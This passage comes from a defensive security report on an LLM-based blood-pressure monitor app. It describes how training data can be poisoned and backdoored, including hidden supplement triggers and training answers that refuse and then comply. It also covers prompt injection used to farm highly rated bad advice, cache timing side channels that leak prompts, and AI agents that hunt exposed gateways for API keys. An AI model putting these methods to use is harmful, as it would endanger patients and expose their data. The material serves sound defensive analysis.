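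Anthropic also mentions concentration on one subject as a sign of someone collecting training data, but this doesn't help identify attackers here because all the monitor's users ask about heart health. Unusually broad coverage of that subject is more suspicious. A patient keeps asking about the same few tablets and gives a plausible series of readings, while someone collecting training data may ask about every blood-pressure drug in turn. A pharmacist or a worried relative could show a similar pattern, so the backend should respond with a lower limit or a human review.

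The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected extraction queries, to make them less useful for training another model. That would be dangerous here, because if the detector wrongly flagged a real patient's questions, the patient would get deliberately worse advice about their medication.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add examples to the training set can change the model for every user, and the change lasts after the attacker has gone. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites research in which a small number of harmful examples made models unsafe. It also cites research on backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only when a chosen trigger appears in the prompt. A backdoored version of the monitor's model could answer normally until someone mentioned a particular supplement, then recommend taking it instead of their tablets. Ordinary safety tests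 would miss this unless they included the trigger.

Reading the training examples may not reveal which ones are poisoned. In one attack that *Safety Offset Learning* cites, the attacker encodes harmful requests and answers so that each example looks innocent. In another, every request is harmless, but the answers first refuse and then comply, which teaches the model to do the same with harmful requests. In both cases the attacker submits their own training files to a fine-tuning service, but a contractor who supplies data to the monitor's developer could use the same methods.

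The risk is greatest if the developer feeds users' conversations back into training, because every customer then supplies training data. An attacker could use prompt injection to get an answer that recommends red ginseng, give it a high rating and repeat this daily. If the developer selects highly rated answers for the next training run, those answers may include the bad advice.

Choosing training conversations by user rating can greatly increase the attacker's share of them. The monitor's 10,000 users ask about 600,000 questions a month, and one account at its daily limit can add 1,500. If the developer picks 1,000 conversations at random, two or three on average will be the attacker's. But suppose honest users give a high rating to only 1 per cent of their answers, or 6,000, while the attacker gives one to all 1,500. If the developer picks 1,000 at random from the highly rated conversations,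 about 200 will be the attacker's, a fifth of the training set.

A limit of one conversation per account would reduce the attacker's 200 examples to one. It would also limit how much of any patient's history enters the training set. It would be safer to use customers' conversations only to learn what people ask, and to have clinicians write or approve every answer the model trains on. The developer should record where each example came from, so they can remove a bad supplier's contributions and retrain from the base model.

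Before release, the developer can ask the old and new models a fixed set of questions and have a clinician check every change in the recommended treatment. The questions should mention many drugs and supplements by name, since any of them could be a trigger. They should also cover topics other than heart health. Cao and colleagues cite research in which training on insecure code made a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. If a problem appears only after release, the developer can switch back to the previous adapter while looking for the training examples that caused it.

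## Shared caches on the inference server

A server that reuses work between customers can leak a user's question, however carefully the model was trained. Providers save money by keeping intermediate results from one prompt and using them for the next. Without seeing the victim's traffic, another customer may then be able to tell from how quickly their own request is answered that somebody recently sent the same text.

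### How a prefix cache works

During prefill, the model calculates two sets of numbers, called key and value tensors, for each token in each layer. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to take information from them. A token's tensors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same 1,000 tokens, the server can calculate those tokens' tensors once and reuse them.

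vLLM stores the tensors in blocks of 16 tokens. It labels each block with a hash that also covers the previous block's label:

label(*n*) = Hash(label(*n* − 1), tokens in block *n*)

Changing one token therefore changes the labels of its block and every later block. When a new prompt arrives, the server looks up the prompt's block labels in order and reuses the stored blocks until it reaches a label that isn't stored.

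Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured how much time caching saved with a 7-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA A100 processor. With a prefix of 2,119 tokens, the first token of the answer took 149.6 milliseconds when the cache held nothing useful and 32.8 milliseconds when it held the whole prefix. With a prefix of 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds. These figures come from the server's counters, so they exclude network delay.

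To find out whether anyone has sent a certain text, an attacker sends it and times the first token. Some providers report how many input tokens came from the cache, which makes timing unnecessary. The attacker's request also enters the cache, so repeating the test soon afterwards would only find the attacker's own copy. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that providers say they keep cached text for between about five minutes and 24 hours.

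### Three attacks with different goals

Addagada distinguishes several attack goals. Reconstruction recovers unknown text, identification picks the right text from a list of candidates, and confirmation tests one specific guess. An attack's success rate for one goal is weak evidence of its success rate for the others.

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that reconstructs users' prompts one token at a time. It exploits servers that prioritize the waiting request with the longest match in the cache. The attacker sends several guesses at the next token, mixed with dummy requests, and the order of the replies reveals which guess matched. When the attacker knew an app's template, 60 requests were enough to recover a user's gender, age, weight and height.

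*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) presents EarlyBird, an attack that also works token by token but uses response times. Its main target is a developer's system prompt. A language model trained on similar prompts suggests the next token, and the attacker repeats each measurement to average out noise. *InputSnatch* (2024) introduces an attack of the same name that fills in the missing parts of a known template. It also targets semantic caches, which match questions by meaning.

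| Attack | What it tries to recover | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| PromptPeek | A user's input, the template around it, or a whole prompt | 99%, 98% and 95%, where the first figure includes partial recoveries |
| EarlyBird | The next token of a system prompt | 89%, with about 111 requests per recovered token |
| InputSnatch, prefix cache | A field in a medical template | 62% for diseases, 13.5% for descriptions of symptoms |
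| InputSnatch, semantic cache | The content of legal questions | 43% to 100%, depending on the area of law |

EarlyBird recovered fewer than 12 tokens on average from the 100 system prompts, out of 200, where it did best, so its 89 per cent does not mean that it recovered 89 per cent of the system prompts. Addagada classes PromptPeek as identification, which fits the simplified version simulated in Addagada's paper, but Wu and colleagues' original attack reconstructs text.

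### A template with a patient number

Token-by-token attacks need a cache that can match a single extra token. With vLLM's blocks, an attacker gets no signal until all 16 tokens in a block are right. If the attacker knows none of them and the model has a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, the number of possibilities is

152,000^16 ≈ 10^83

No attacker could try every possible block, but an app's template can supply most of the text in one. Suppose the monitor's prompt contains a long system prompt, then "Patient number", eight digits and a fixed instruction to explain the readings. An attacker who knows the template has at most 10^8 numbers to try, and trying them all within 24 hours would take almost 1,160 requests a second. If the attacker already knows a patient's number, a single request is enough, in principle, to check whether that patient has used the service recently. Someone with a clinic's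 list of patient numbers could check every patient on it with one request each.

This attack works only if the attacker shares a cache with the monitor, can write the whole prompt, and can predict the rest of the block. If the latest blood-pressure reading falls in the same block as the number, the attacker has to guess both.

Timing one block is also difficult, so the attack is much harder than it would seem from the number of requests alone. The system prompt is in the cache whether or not the patient has used the app, so guessing the number correctly saves the server only the work for one more block. At the rate Addagada measured, 16 tokens take about 0.9 milliseconds, compared with 117 milliseconds for the whole prefix. An attacker who could also predict the text that follows would get a larger signal.

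### When the signal survives

In *CacheSolidarity* (2026), Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues found that cache hits are easiest to detect when the shared prefix is long, the model is large and the server is lightly loaded. Faster processors narrow the timing gap between hits and misses because they recalculate uncached text more quickly. The gap was negligible with a half-billion-parameter model.

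Even modest load can hide much of the timing signal. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, tested a live server that other people were using. The average timing gap between cache hits and misses was 0.78 standard deviations, and it fell to 0.21 when two programs began sending extra requests.

Sun and Xiao found a way around this. Servers process waiting requests in steps, usually in order of arrival, so when a cache hit removes some work, every request queued behind it can finish earlier. The attacker therefore sends short requests before and after the test text and counts the steps in which they finish.

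Sun and Xiao measure success as the chance of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache, minus the chance of answering "cached" when it isn't. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. For a single 16-token block on an idle server, timing the test request itself scored 0.07, while timing the requests behind it scored 0.99. With realistic traffic at up to half the server's capacity, the method scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Each test took 20 to 176 requests. A patient number is far shorter than 256 tokens, so the attacker would need a quiet server or a good guess at the text after it.

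The victim's wifi or 5G connection makes no difference to these attacks, because the attacker times their own requests. An attacker using a phone would struggle to detect a one-millisecond gap, since a wireless link's delay can vary by more than that. Sun and Xiao's method tolerates errors of up to about 38 milliseconds in the arrival times of replies, but it only works if the requests reach the server in order and in a short burst. They did not test it over long internet routes or against a commercial service. An attacker can avoid the wireless link by renting a server near the provider's data centre.

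*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested commercial services for caching from a rented server. With 4,096-token prompts and 250 pairs of measurements, timing clearly revealed caching at Fireworks, where hits were about 40 milliseconds faster than misses. Timing was less dependable at OpenAI and Groq, but both reported how many tokens were cached, which revealed the hits.

### Separate caches and secret salts

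A provider can prevent these attacks between customers by giving each one a separate cache. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and Anthropic's own service separates them by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account. The server can still reuse its work on a customer's own text, but it has to repeat that work for each customer when several share the same text. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that separate caches increased the time to the first token by 2 to 9 per cent with a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8 to 39 per cent with a 70-billion-parameter one.

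A salt achieves the same separation inside one physical cache. The server derives a secret value for each customer and includes it in the first block's hash:

label(1) = Hash(customer's salt, tokens in block 1)

vLLM accepts a salt with each request and uses it to calculate the label of the first cached block. Every later label depends on the first, so two customers with different salts get different labels throughout, even for identical prompts, and can't share cached blocks. Calculating a label takes about a millionth of a second, so almost all the added computing time comes from the lost sharing.

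Addagada proposes adding the salt only where prompts diverge, which would preserve most of the sharing. For the monitor, that would be after the system prompt and before the patient number. Addagada estimates from the earlier measurements that, with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, the time to first token would be 41.2 milliseconds, which would keep 93 per cent of the saving. vLLM currently applies its salt only from the start of the prompt.

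Splitting a prompt correctly into shared and private parts matters even more for cost. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) modelled 5,713 requests that began with long public instructions. Separating only the private part cost 1.7 to 2.5 per cent more than sharing everything, while separating whole prompts cost 2.3 to 3.1 times as much. The developer has to be certain that the shared part contains nothing private, because anyone can still test whether that part is in the cache.

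Addagada's full defence, KVGov, combines salting with checks for suspicious customers. Addagada tested it only in simulation, where it cut the success rate of all three attacks from 100 per cent to zero. The paper acknowledges that both figures follow from how the simulation was set up. How the hash works is better evidence for salting, because an attacker who doesn't know the victim's salt cannot produce a matching label.

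### Defences that hide or limit hits

Other defences keep one shared cache and try to make hits harder to exploit. CacheSolidarity records which customer created each block. When a different customer reuses a block, the system flags it and restricts later reuse. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70 per cent more reuse than with separate caches, and up to 30 per cent less delay. But another customer's first hit goes through normally, and an attacker needs only one hit to confirm a patient number. Sun and Xiao detected that first hit with a score of 0.98, and could detect the flags almost as well.

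*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) counts how many different continuations people try after a sensitive prefix. Once there are too many, it delays each answer's whole stream so that a cache hit looks like a miss. The processor still skips the cached work, which allowed the server to handle up to 1.6 times as many requests as with separate caches. Yan and Zhang acknowledge that Mirage does not hide the first few probes. It would also have difficulty with the monitor, because 10,000 patients with different numbers after the same system prompt look much like an attacker trying 10,000 numbers.

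Delaying only the request that hit the cache has another weakness, because the requests queued behind it can still reveal the hit. They did so with scores of 0.96 to 0.99 when Sun and Xiao tested an idealised version that hid everything about the hit itself. Adding random delays to every answer works only if the delays are long. To reduce the score to 0.1, the average delay had to be between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds, depending on the length of the cached text and how the attacker's requests were arranged. In KVGov's simulation, random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds was enough to stop PromptPeek.

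Sun and Xiao also prove that whenever customers get faster answers because of text that others have sent, the speed carries information about that text. A defence that leaks nothing can still save the provider computing time, but it cannot use that saving to answer customers faster. For text as sensitive as a patient's readings, separation is therefore safer.

### Caches that match by meaning

A semantic cache stores the model's answers. It converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and if a new question is close enough to an old one, it returns the old answer without running the model. Such a hit takes milliseconds, while a miss can take seconds, and the difference is noticeable even over wifi or 5G. Song and colleagues distinguished hits from misses with 81 per cent accuracy after one attempt and 95 per cent after five, using the default settings of GPTCache,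 an open-source semantic cache.

Salting does not protect these caches, because they match questions by similarity, and adding a secret value to a label doesn't change how similar two questions are. The service must limit each search to the user's own stored questions. Song and colleagues suggest removing private details from a question before the search, which added about 4 per cent to the overhead in early tests, but the question's topic can be private too.

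A shared semantic cache would also be unsafe for the monitor. It may match two questions about a missed tablet even if one person's reading is 126 over 80 and the other's is 162 over 95. The second person could then receive advice meant for the first. The developer could still share clinician-written answers to general questions, such as how to fit the cuff.

### One provider account for every user

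A provider separates customers by account. The monitor's backend sends every user's questions through one account, so the provider treats all 10,000 users as a single customer.

Gateways can also let customers share a provider's cache. Sun and colleagues connected five open-source gateways to OpenAI and Anthropic, with two gateway customers sharing one provider credential. One customer sent a long random text, then the other sent the same text. In every case, the provider reported that the second customer's request had used the cache. Fahey found no cache sharing between separate accounts when calling three providers directly, but found it at all three through the gateway OpenRouter. The sharing stopped when each customer supplied their own provider key.

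An attacker can also use reported token counts to reconstruct a prompt without measuring timing. On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues recovered a sequence of eight words that they had planted from a second account. Each position had only four candidate words, and two attempts with eight candidates per position stopped early because a cache entry was missing. The result shows that the method can work, but not that an attacker could easily recover ordinary sentences.

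The order of the prompt's parts affects what one user of the monitor can learn about another. If the question comes straight after the shared system prompt, anyone can type "I forgot my tablet yesterday. Should I take two tonight?" and test whether someone else has asked exactly that. If the backend inserts the patient number from the user's login before the question, the prompts differ from that point on, and no other user can make theirs match. A secret random marker for each user is better because it also protects against someone who shares the cache and can write whole prompts.

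The marker is ordinary text, so it works with any provider, and users still share the cached system prompt that comes before it. In Sun and colleagues' tests, it took up 17 to 24 tokens. Local models completed 79 or 85 of 100 tasks correctly with the marker, down from 100 without it, though a commercial model showed no such loss in a small trial. The developer should therefore repeat the monitor's medical tests with the marker in place.

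Separate provider accounts are impractical for 10,000 users, since Anthropic allows only 100 workspaces per organisation. OpenAI accepts a cache key with each request, and giving each customer a different secret key stopped the sharing in all three of Sun and colleagues' trials. But OpenAI documents the key as a way to route requests, not as a security control, and Fahey warns that two keys may still lead to the same cache. If the developer runs the model on their own vLLM server, the backend can set a salt for each user and should ignore any salt the client sends. In every design, the backend should remove the count of cached tokens before returning the answer to the phone.

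## Gateways, logs and stored prompts in the cloud

Someone who breaks into the servers behind the TLS connection can read a patient's question directly, whereas a customer who shares a cache can only infer it from timings or token counts.

| Place | Readable contents | What an intruder gains |
|---|---|---|
| Backend | Incoming questions, readings and access tokens, and the system prompt | Every user's live traffic and control of the answers |
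| Gateway | Prompts and answers, and the keys for one or more providers | The traffic of every app that uses the gateway, and paid model access |
| Logs and databases | Past conversations and account details | Months of history in one download |
| Inference server | Prompts in memory, cached results, and the model's weights | Live prompts and an exact copy of the domain model |

An attacker on hotel wifi who exploits a faulty certificate check gets one user's question and a week of readings. The monitor's 10,000 users send 20,000 questions a day. If the backend stores conversations for *R* days and an intruder goes unnoticed for *L* days, the intruder can read about

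20,000 × (*R* + *L*)

questions. With a year of stored conversations and three weeks unnoticed, as in the METR theft, that is 7.7 million. If the backend deletes conversations after a day, it is 440,000.

### Inference servers open to the internet

Some operators leave the model's own server open to anyone. Hou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched an index of internet-connected machines for 15 programs for running language models or building services on them. They found 320,102 public services as of April 2025, including 155,423 copies of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, and 6,077 of vLLM. Over 40 per cent used plain HTTP. The total also includes 29,057 copies of Jupyter Notebook and FastAPI, general programming tools that may have had no connection with a language model.

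The researchers then sent requests without logging in. Ollama servers answered over 35 per cent of them, while Open WebUI and Gradio, two programs that provide chat pages and demonstrations, answered less than 0.1 per cent. These are shares of requests, and one server can answer some kinds of request and refuse others, so the share of Ollama servers that were open may differ. An earlier version of the study, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025), says they tested samples chosen for a 5 per cent margin of error at 95 per cent confidence. The usual formula gives a sample of about 384 services per category.

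Ollama does not require a login by default, so a stranger who can reach an open server can list, use or delete its models. Those functions do not return other people's conversations. However, the study also cites an Ollama flaw that let outsiders run their own code, which could expose everything on the machine. If the monitor's developer runs the model on vLLM, the server should be on a private network that accepts connections only from the backend.

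### AI agents that hunt for gateway keys

Gateways are more attractive targets because they often hold keys for several providers. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by the security company Wiz of public installations of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway. Of the 3,074 installations scanned, 294 accepted a default administrator key or required no login (The Hacker News, *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key*, 2026).

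Wiz found a flaw that let a caller open a session with an arbitrary token, and confirmed it on hundreds of public gateways. A second flaw let someone with administrator access run code with full control of the machine, which exposed the cloud account's credentials in Wiz's tests. *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, October 2026) reported that users should install a patch immediately.

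These scans measured exposure, but much of the evidence that attackers exploit it comes from decoy servers. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), hrbrmstr describes placing fake Amazon cloud credentials in readable files. Over six days, one operator took 53 of them and tried each one on Amazon's model service within ten seconds. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz's decoys also recorded credential theft.

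Amazon's decoys captured the attackers' own prompts. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, wrote in November that from October 3 to November 5, 2026, the decoys received requests from AI agents running on ARTEX. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes ARTEX as an open-source program that turns a goal written in ordinary language into hacking commands. ARTEX has no model of its own, so it sends prompts to an outside one.

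The decoys posed as model servers, and the attackers' agents used them as such. According to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026), each agent therefore sent its instructions, tool-use history and findings to Amazon, which operated the decoys and read everything they received.

The records described work against "hundreds of targets". In one campaign, agents searched for LiteLLM, Dify (a program for building AI apps) and similar software. They got in through unfinished installations, management pages without a login, default passwords and known flaws, then extracted the provider keys, tested them and pooled the ones that worked. *Pirater pour survivre* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the attackers then used the stolen keys to run their own agents.

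The agents graded a lead as level 1, a key that made a working call as level 2, and a measurable gain, such as readable data or a balance to spend, as level 3. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out that this evidence comes from decoys, not from victims' investigations. A level 2 entry is still good evidence that a key was stolen, provided the agent recorded the result correctly, but it does not show that anyone read the conversations passing through that gateway.

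There are confirmed break-ins too. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* reports that on June 12, 2026, the security company Darktrace caught a cloud server mining cryptocurrency. The server was named LiteLLM-Proxy and had access to Amazon's models. The mining shows that an intruder could run software there, but it doesn't show that they took prompts or keys. Four days earlier, according to the security company Brandefense, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a LiteLLM flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

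A gateway can also be compromised before anyone installs it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a criminal group put malicious code in the LiteLLM gateway in March. Strong passwords don't protect against such code, so developers should install checked versions rather than take each new release automatically. The monitor uses one model from one provider, so its developer can leave out the gateway. A developer who needs one should keep its management pages off the public internet and replace every provider key if the gateway was ever exposed.

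### Conversations in open storage

An app can also expose its users' data through badly configured cloud storage. The Cybernews study that found embedded secrets in 72 per cent of Android AI apps also found hundreds of publicly readable Google Cloud storage areas, containing over 200 million files, and 285 databases on Firebase, Google's service for app developers, that required no login. About 42 per cent of those databases contained a table named "poc", short for proof of concept, which suggests that an outsider had already accessed them. The file count is a poor guide to how many conversations were exposed, since an app may store pictures and other material in the same place.

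A clearer case involves Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' questions to other companies' models. In early 2026, 404 Media reported that a researcher could access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users through a misconfigured Firebase database. The database distinguished logged-in users from others, but anyone could become a logged-in user. The researcher examined a sample and confirmed that real conversations were readable, though this does not establish that a criminal copied them.

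### Checking the owner of every conversation

A login identifies the user, but the backend must still check what that user may read. Suppose the monitor's app requests conversation 48210 and the backend looks it up by number alone. A logged-in user can change the number to 48211 and receive another patient's history. A script could try every number the same way. Attestation does not prevent this, because the attacker can use a genuine app and their own account.

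The backend should return a conversation only if

owner stored with the conversation = account in the verified access token

The safest way to check that a conversation belongs to the account requesting it is to include both the conversation number and the account in the database search. A request for somebody else's conversation then gets the same "not found" reply as a request for one that does not exist. The same check must cover deleting, exporting and searching conversations, and opening attached files. OWASP's security standard, which Application Security Standards cites, requires protection against this attack and requires a trusted service to enforce access rules, so a check inside the app is not enough.

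Long random identifiers make guessing impractical, but they can leak through logs, shared links and screenshots, so they do not replace the ownership check. If an app reads its database directly, as many Firebase apps do, the developer has to write the check into the database's rules. A rule that admits any logged-in user is not enough. The developer can test the checks by creating two accounts and trying every function from one with the other's identifiers.

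### Theft of the fine-tuned weights

An intruder who reaches the inference server can copy the model. According to a SiliconANGLE article, a September 2026 report by Google Threat Intelligence Group says that Google's investigators worked on several extortion cases at media, technology and healthcare companies. The thieves had copied the companies' own models, along with their prompts and source code. One group stole a healthcare company's drug research and its own model, then demanded money not to release them. These investigated thefts are stronger evidence than a count of open servers, though the article does not say how the thieves reached the models.

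In March, Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) said that the most pressing problems were rarely AI-specific attacks such as model theft. The later cases are consistent with this, since the thieves took models along with other company files. The defences are also familiar and include giving few accounts access to the weights and raising an alarm when one of them downloads a large file.

For a model like the monitor's, however, the file may be small. LoRA adds *r* × (*m* + *n*) weights to a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, where *r* is a small number that the developer chooses. If the developer tunes all the main matrices of Llama 3.1 8B with *r* = 16, the adapter has about 42 million weights and takes up 84 megabytes. The base model is public, and this one file contains everything the developer's training added.

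A thief who copies the weights file gets the exact model rather than the imitation a competitor could build by collecting its answers. The developer cannot withdraw the weights after the theft, although it can replace a stolen key. The thief can also calculate token probabilities without any query limit and use them to test whether particular patients' messages were in the training data.

### Storing less text

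Deleting conversations sooner reduces what an intruder can take, as long as the deletion covers every copy, including any in backups, crash reports, a gateway's records and the provider's logs. In January 2025, Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone could access without a password. It contained over a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys.

A court order can also override a provider's promise to delete data. In 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output it would normally have deleted. The order did not affect business customers whose agreements kept OpenAI from storing their data. The monitor's developer should ask for such an agreement and check which features it does not cover.

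The developer rarely needs to keep the text of conversations in the backend's logs. To detect abuse and faults, it can record the time, a random account code, the number of tokens, the model version and whether a filter stopped the answer. Logging the full text and using software to remove names and numbers is a weaker safeguard, because the software might leave medical history such as "I stopped my amlodipine in March because my ankles swelled".

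Redaction is more useful for text about to leave the developer's servers. Pydantic's *One key in, no keys out* gives the example of a support chat into which a customer has pasted a cloud key. A backend can recognise and remove many such keys because they follow known formats, but removing the drug's name would make the question useless.

Encrypting the database protects the data on a stolen disk or backup, but an intruder who controls the backend can usually decrypt it as the backend does. Keeping the history on the phone avoids this central store, though each new request still passes through the backend.

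### Relays that hide who is asking

A relay can keep the backend's operator from knowing who sent a prompt. In Oblivious HTTP, an IETF standard, the phone encrypts its request with the backend's public key and sends it through a relay run by another company. The relay company can see the phone's address but cannot decrypt the request, while the backend's operator can read the request but sees only the relay's address. If the two companies share their records, they can link the request to the phone.

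An ordinary access token would undo this by identifying the account. The developer can use a blind signature instead, which lets the backend approve a token without seeing it. The phone chooses a random token *m* and a random number *b*. The backend has a public key (*e*, *N*) and a secret number *d*. In simplified form, calculating modulo *N*, the phone sends *m* × *b*^*e*, and the backend signs it:

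(*m* × *b*^*e*)^*d* = *m*^*d* × *b*

The phone divides by *b* to get *m*^*d*, a valid signature on *m*. When the phone later sends a question with *m* and *m*^*d*, the backend can verify the signature but cannot link it to the account that received it. If each account gets 50 tokens a day and each token works once, the monitor's usage limit still applies.

Relays cannot hide identifying details in the prompt. A patient number or a name reveals the sender, and a distinctive series of readings can link several questions to one person. The backend also cannot load a stored history without identifying the account, so the phone has to send any earlier messages the model needs.

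### How Apple's Private Cloud Compute works

Confidential computing is meant to keep the operator from reading the text itself. The server's processor encrypts or isolates the memory the model runs in, so the cloud company's administrators cannot read it. The server also produces an attestation, which is signed evidence of the software it is running. Before sending a prompt, the client checks this evidence and encrypts the prompt so that only the attested software can decrypt it.

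Apple announced a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests too demanding for its models on the phone. Apple's security documentation describes a request roughly as follows:

1. **Choosing servers.** The phone receives a small set of candidate servers with their public keys and attestations. The service that chooses them does not know which user is asking, so a compromised server cannot easily attract one person's requests.
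2. **Checking the software.** The phone compares each server's software with a public log to which Apple can add entries but from which it cannot quietly remove them. It refuses any server whose software is not in the log.
3. **Sending the prompt.** The phone encrypts the request to the accepted servers' keys. The request travels through another company's relay with a one-time credential based on a blind signature.
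4. **Answering.** A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data. The software has no remote login for administrators and no general logging, and can export only a fixed set of approved measurements.

Apple publishes the software images so that outside researchers can inspect them, and pays rewards for reports of serious flaws. The public log makes it hard to secretly run altered software for selected users. Users still depend on Apple for the hardware and for the code on the phone that performs the checks. Attestation also identifies only which software is running, not whether it is free of mistakes.

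### What a small developer can build

Apple built Private Cloud Compute for its own features, not as a place for other companies to run fine-tuned models. The monitor's developer could build something similar by renting a confidential virtual machine with an AMD or Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor that supports confidential computing. An open model, the heart-health adapter and vLLM would all run inside it. The phone would need to accept the server only if

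chip maker's signature is valid, software fingerprint is on the published list, and the encryption key is in the signed report

In a 2024 benchmark of NVIDIA's H100 processor, Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that confidential mode reduced performance by less than 7 per cent for most typical queries. The price of renting a machine all day may matter more for a small service. If one suitable server cost $8 an hour, the developer would pay $192 a day, or $384 with a spare, compared with $135 for ordinary use of the hosted model.

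The developer would also have to move much of the backend into the attested machine, including the steps that add the system prompt and check the answer for dose changes. If the existing backend decrypts the question to do this work, an intruder there can still read everything it decrypts. Logins and billing can stay outside. A commercial provider's ordinary fine-tuning service does not fit this design unless it provides the phone with attestation for the server that runs the tuned model.

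This arrangement would protect patients well from a curious cloud administrator or an intruder in the surrounding network. It would protect them less from the developer, who writes both the app and the server software and could update the app to accept a different server. Publishing the server's code and having outsiders rebuild it would make such a change easier to detect. Few small companies could attract as much scrutiny as Apple, so the developer would probably have to pay for an audit.

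### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken the hardware protections that this design relies on. In the 2025 Battering RAM attack, they fitted a device costing about $50 between a server's processor and its memory. The device behaved normally while the server started, then redirected memory addresses, which gave the researchers access to protected memory on Intel and AMD systems that used older DDR4 memory.

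TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extended attacks of this kind to newer DDR5 servers with equipment costing under $1,000. The processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. By recording the encrypted traffic while a processor signed an attestation, the researchers worked out a secret number *k* that the signature used once. An attestation signature contains two public numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

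*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k* (mod *q*)

where *h* is a hash of the report, *q* is a public constant and *d* is the private attestation key. Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange the equation to find the key:

*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r* (mod *q*)

With the signing key *d*, an attacker can sign a report that describes the monitor's approved software while running something else on an unprotected machine. The app would accept the report and encrypt the patient's question to the attacker's key. The researchers showed that forged processor attestations could also undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing, without breaking the graphics processor's own encryption.

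Both attacks require physical access to a server, and Intel's and AMD's products are not meant to withstand such attacks. A remote thief looking for gateway keys could not carry them out, but a dishonest data-centre employee might. If the app accepts any genuine chip, a forger needs only one compatible server, which could be their own. The monitor's app should therefore also require evidence from the cloud company that the server is in its data centre, which means trusting that company to control who can touch its machines.

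## Comparing designs, testing them and meeting product-security law

Confidential computing protects a question after it leaves the phone. The monitor's developer could also remove identifying details before the phone sends the question, or have the phone answer it. The table compares these two options with calling the provider directly and calling it through a backend. The last two designs in the table are assumed to include a backend as well.

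| Design | Attackers who lose something | New weaknesses | Delay, accuracy and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls the provider | None, though an intruder has no backend to break into | Anyone can extract the key and the system prompt | No extra delay; replacing a leaked key means updating every phone |
| Phone calls a backend | Device owner and key thief | One server handles every user's questions | A short extra hop; someone has to run and secure the server |
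| Phone redacts the question first | Cloud intruder or insider, who gets fewer names | The filter misses details, and the owner can remove it | Usually tens of milliseconds; less specific answers; patterns and word lists to maintain |
| Phone answers, with the cloud as fallback | Network observers, fellow customers and cloud intruders, for questions that stay on the phone | The owner can copy the weights; an attacker can block the fallback | Possibly seconds of delay; weaker answers; a model to test on many kinds of phone |

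None of these designs stops someone who hides instructions in a clinic letter.

### How much identifying detail survives redaction

A redaction program replaces each personal detail with a placeholder such as [PERSON_1], and the phone can put the real names back into the answer. The program uses fixed patterns to find email addresses and phone numbers. It can search for the user's exact name because the app already stores it. To find other people's names, the program needs a named-entity recogniser, a small model that labels people and places in text.

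Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, compared these methods on 100 invented résumés containing 900 personal details. Matching patterns and the known name caught 88.9 per cent of the details in 0.2 milliseconds, missing only the name of each person's reference. Three versions with a recogniser caught every detail, in 13 to 38 milliseconds. But all the résumés had the same layout, and the references shared just five names, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well these versions would work on patients' own messages. The test ran on a workstation. On a phone ten times slower, redaction would still take under 0.4 seconds, but loading the recogniser could take 14 seconds or more, so the app should load it in advance.

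A more varied test found more leaks. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, used 500 invented texts with 1,946 personal details. With patterns alone, 81 per cent of the details remained at least partly readable. Adding a recogniser reduced this to 15.3 per cent. It caught every email address and phone number, but 12 per cent of people's names and 26 per cent of organisations' names survived in full. If each detail has the same independent chance of surviving, the chance that a message with four details exposes at least part of one is

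1 − (1 − 0.153)^4 = 49 per cent

Patterns written for a particular app can help a lot. Employee numbers survived 80 per cent of the time before Agyemang and colleagues added a pattern for the numbers' format, and none survived afterwards. The monitor's developer could add a pattern for patient numbers.

Redaction does much less for text that identifies someone without naming them. A user might write, "I'm the only midwife on the island, and my pressure has been high since the twins." Agyemang and colleagues had a language model judge whether 20 such texts identified their subject. It judged that 19 did before redaction and 19 afterwards. When a local model also rephrased the redacted texts, all 20 were judged identifiable, and the rephrasing added more than a second and a half of delay.

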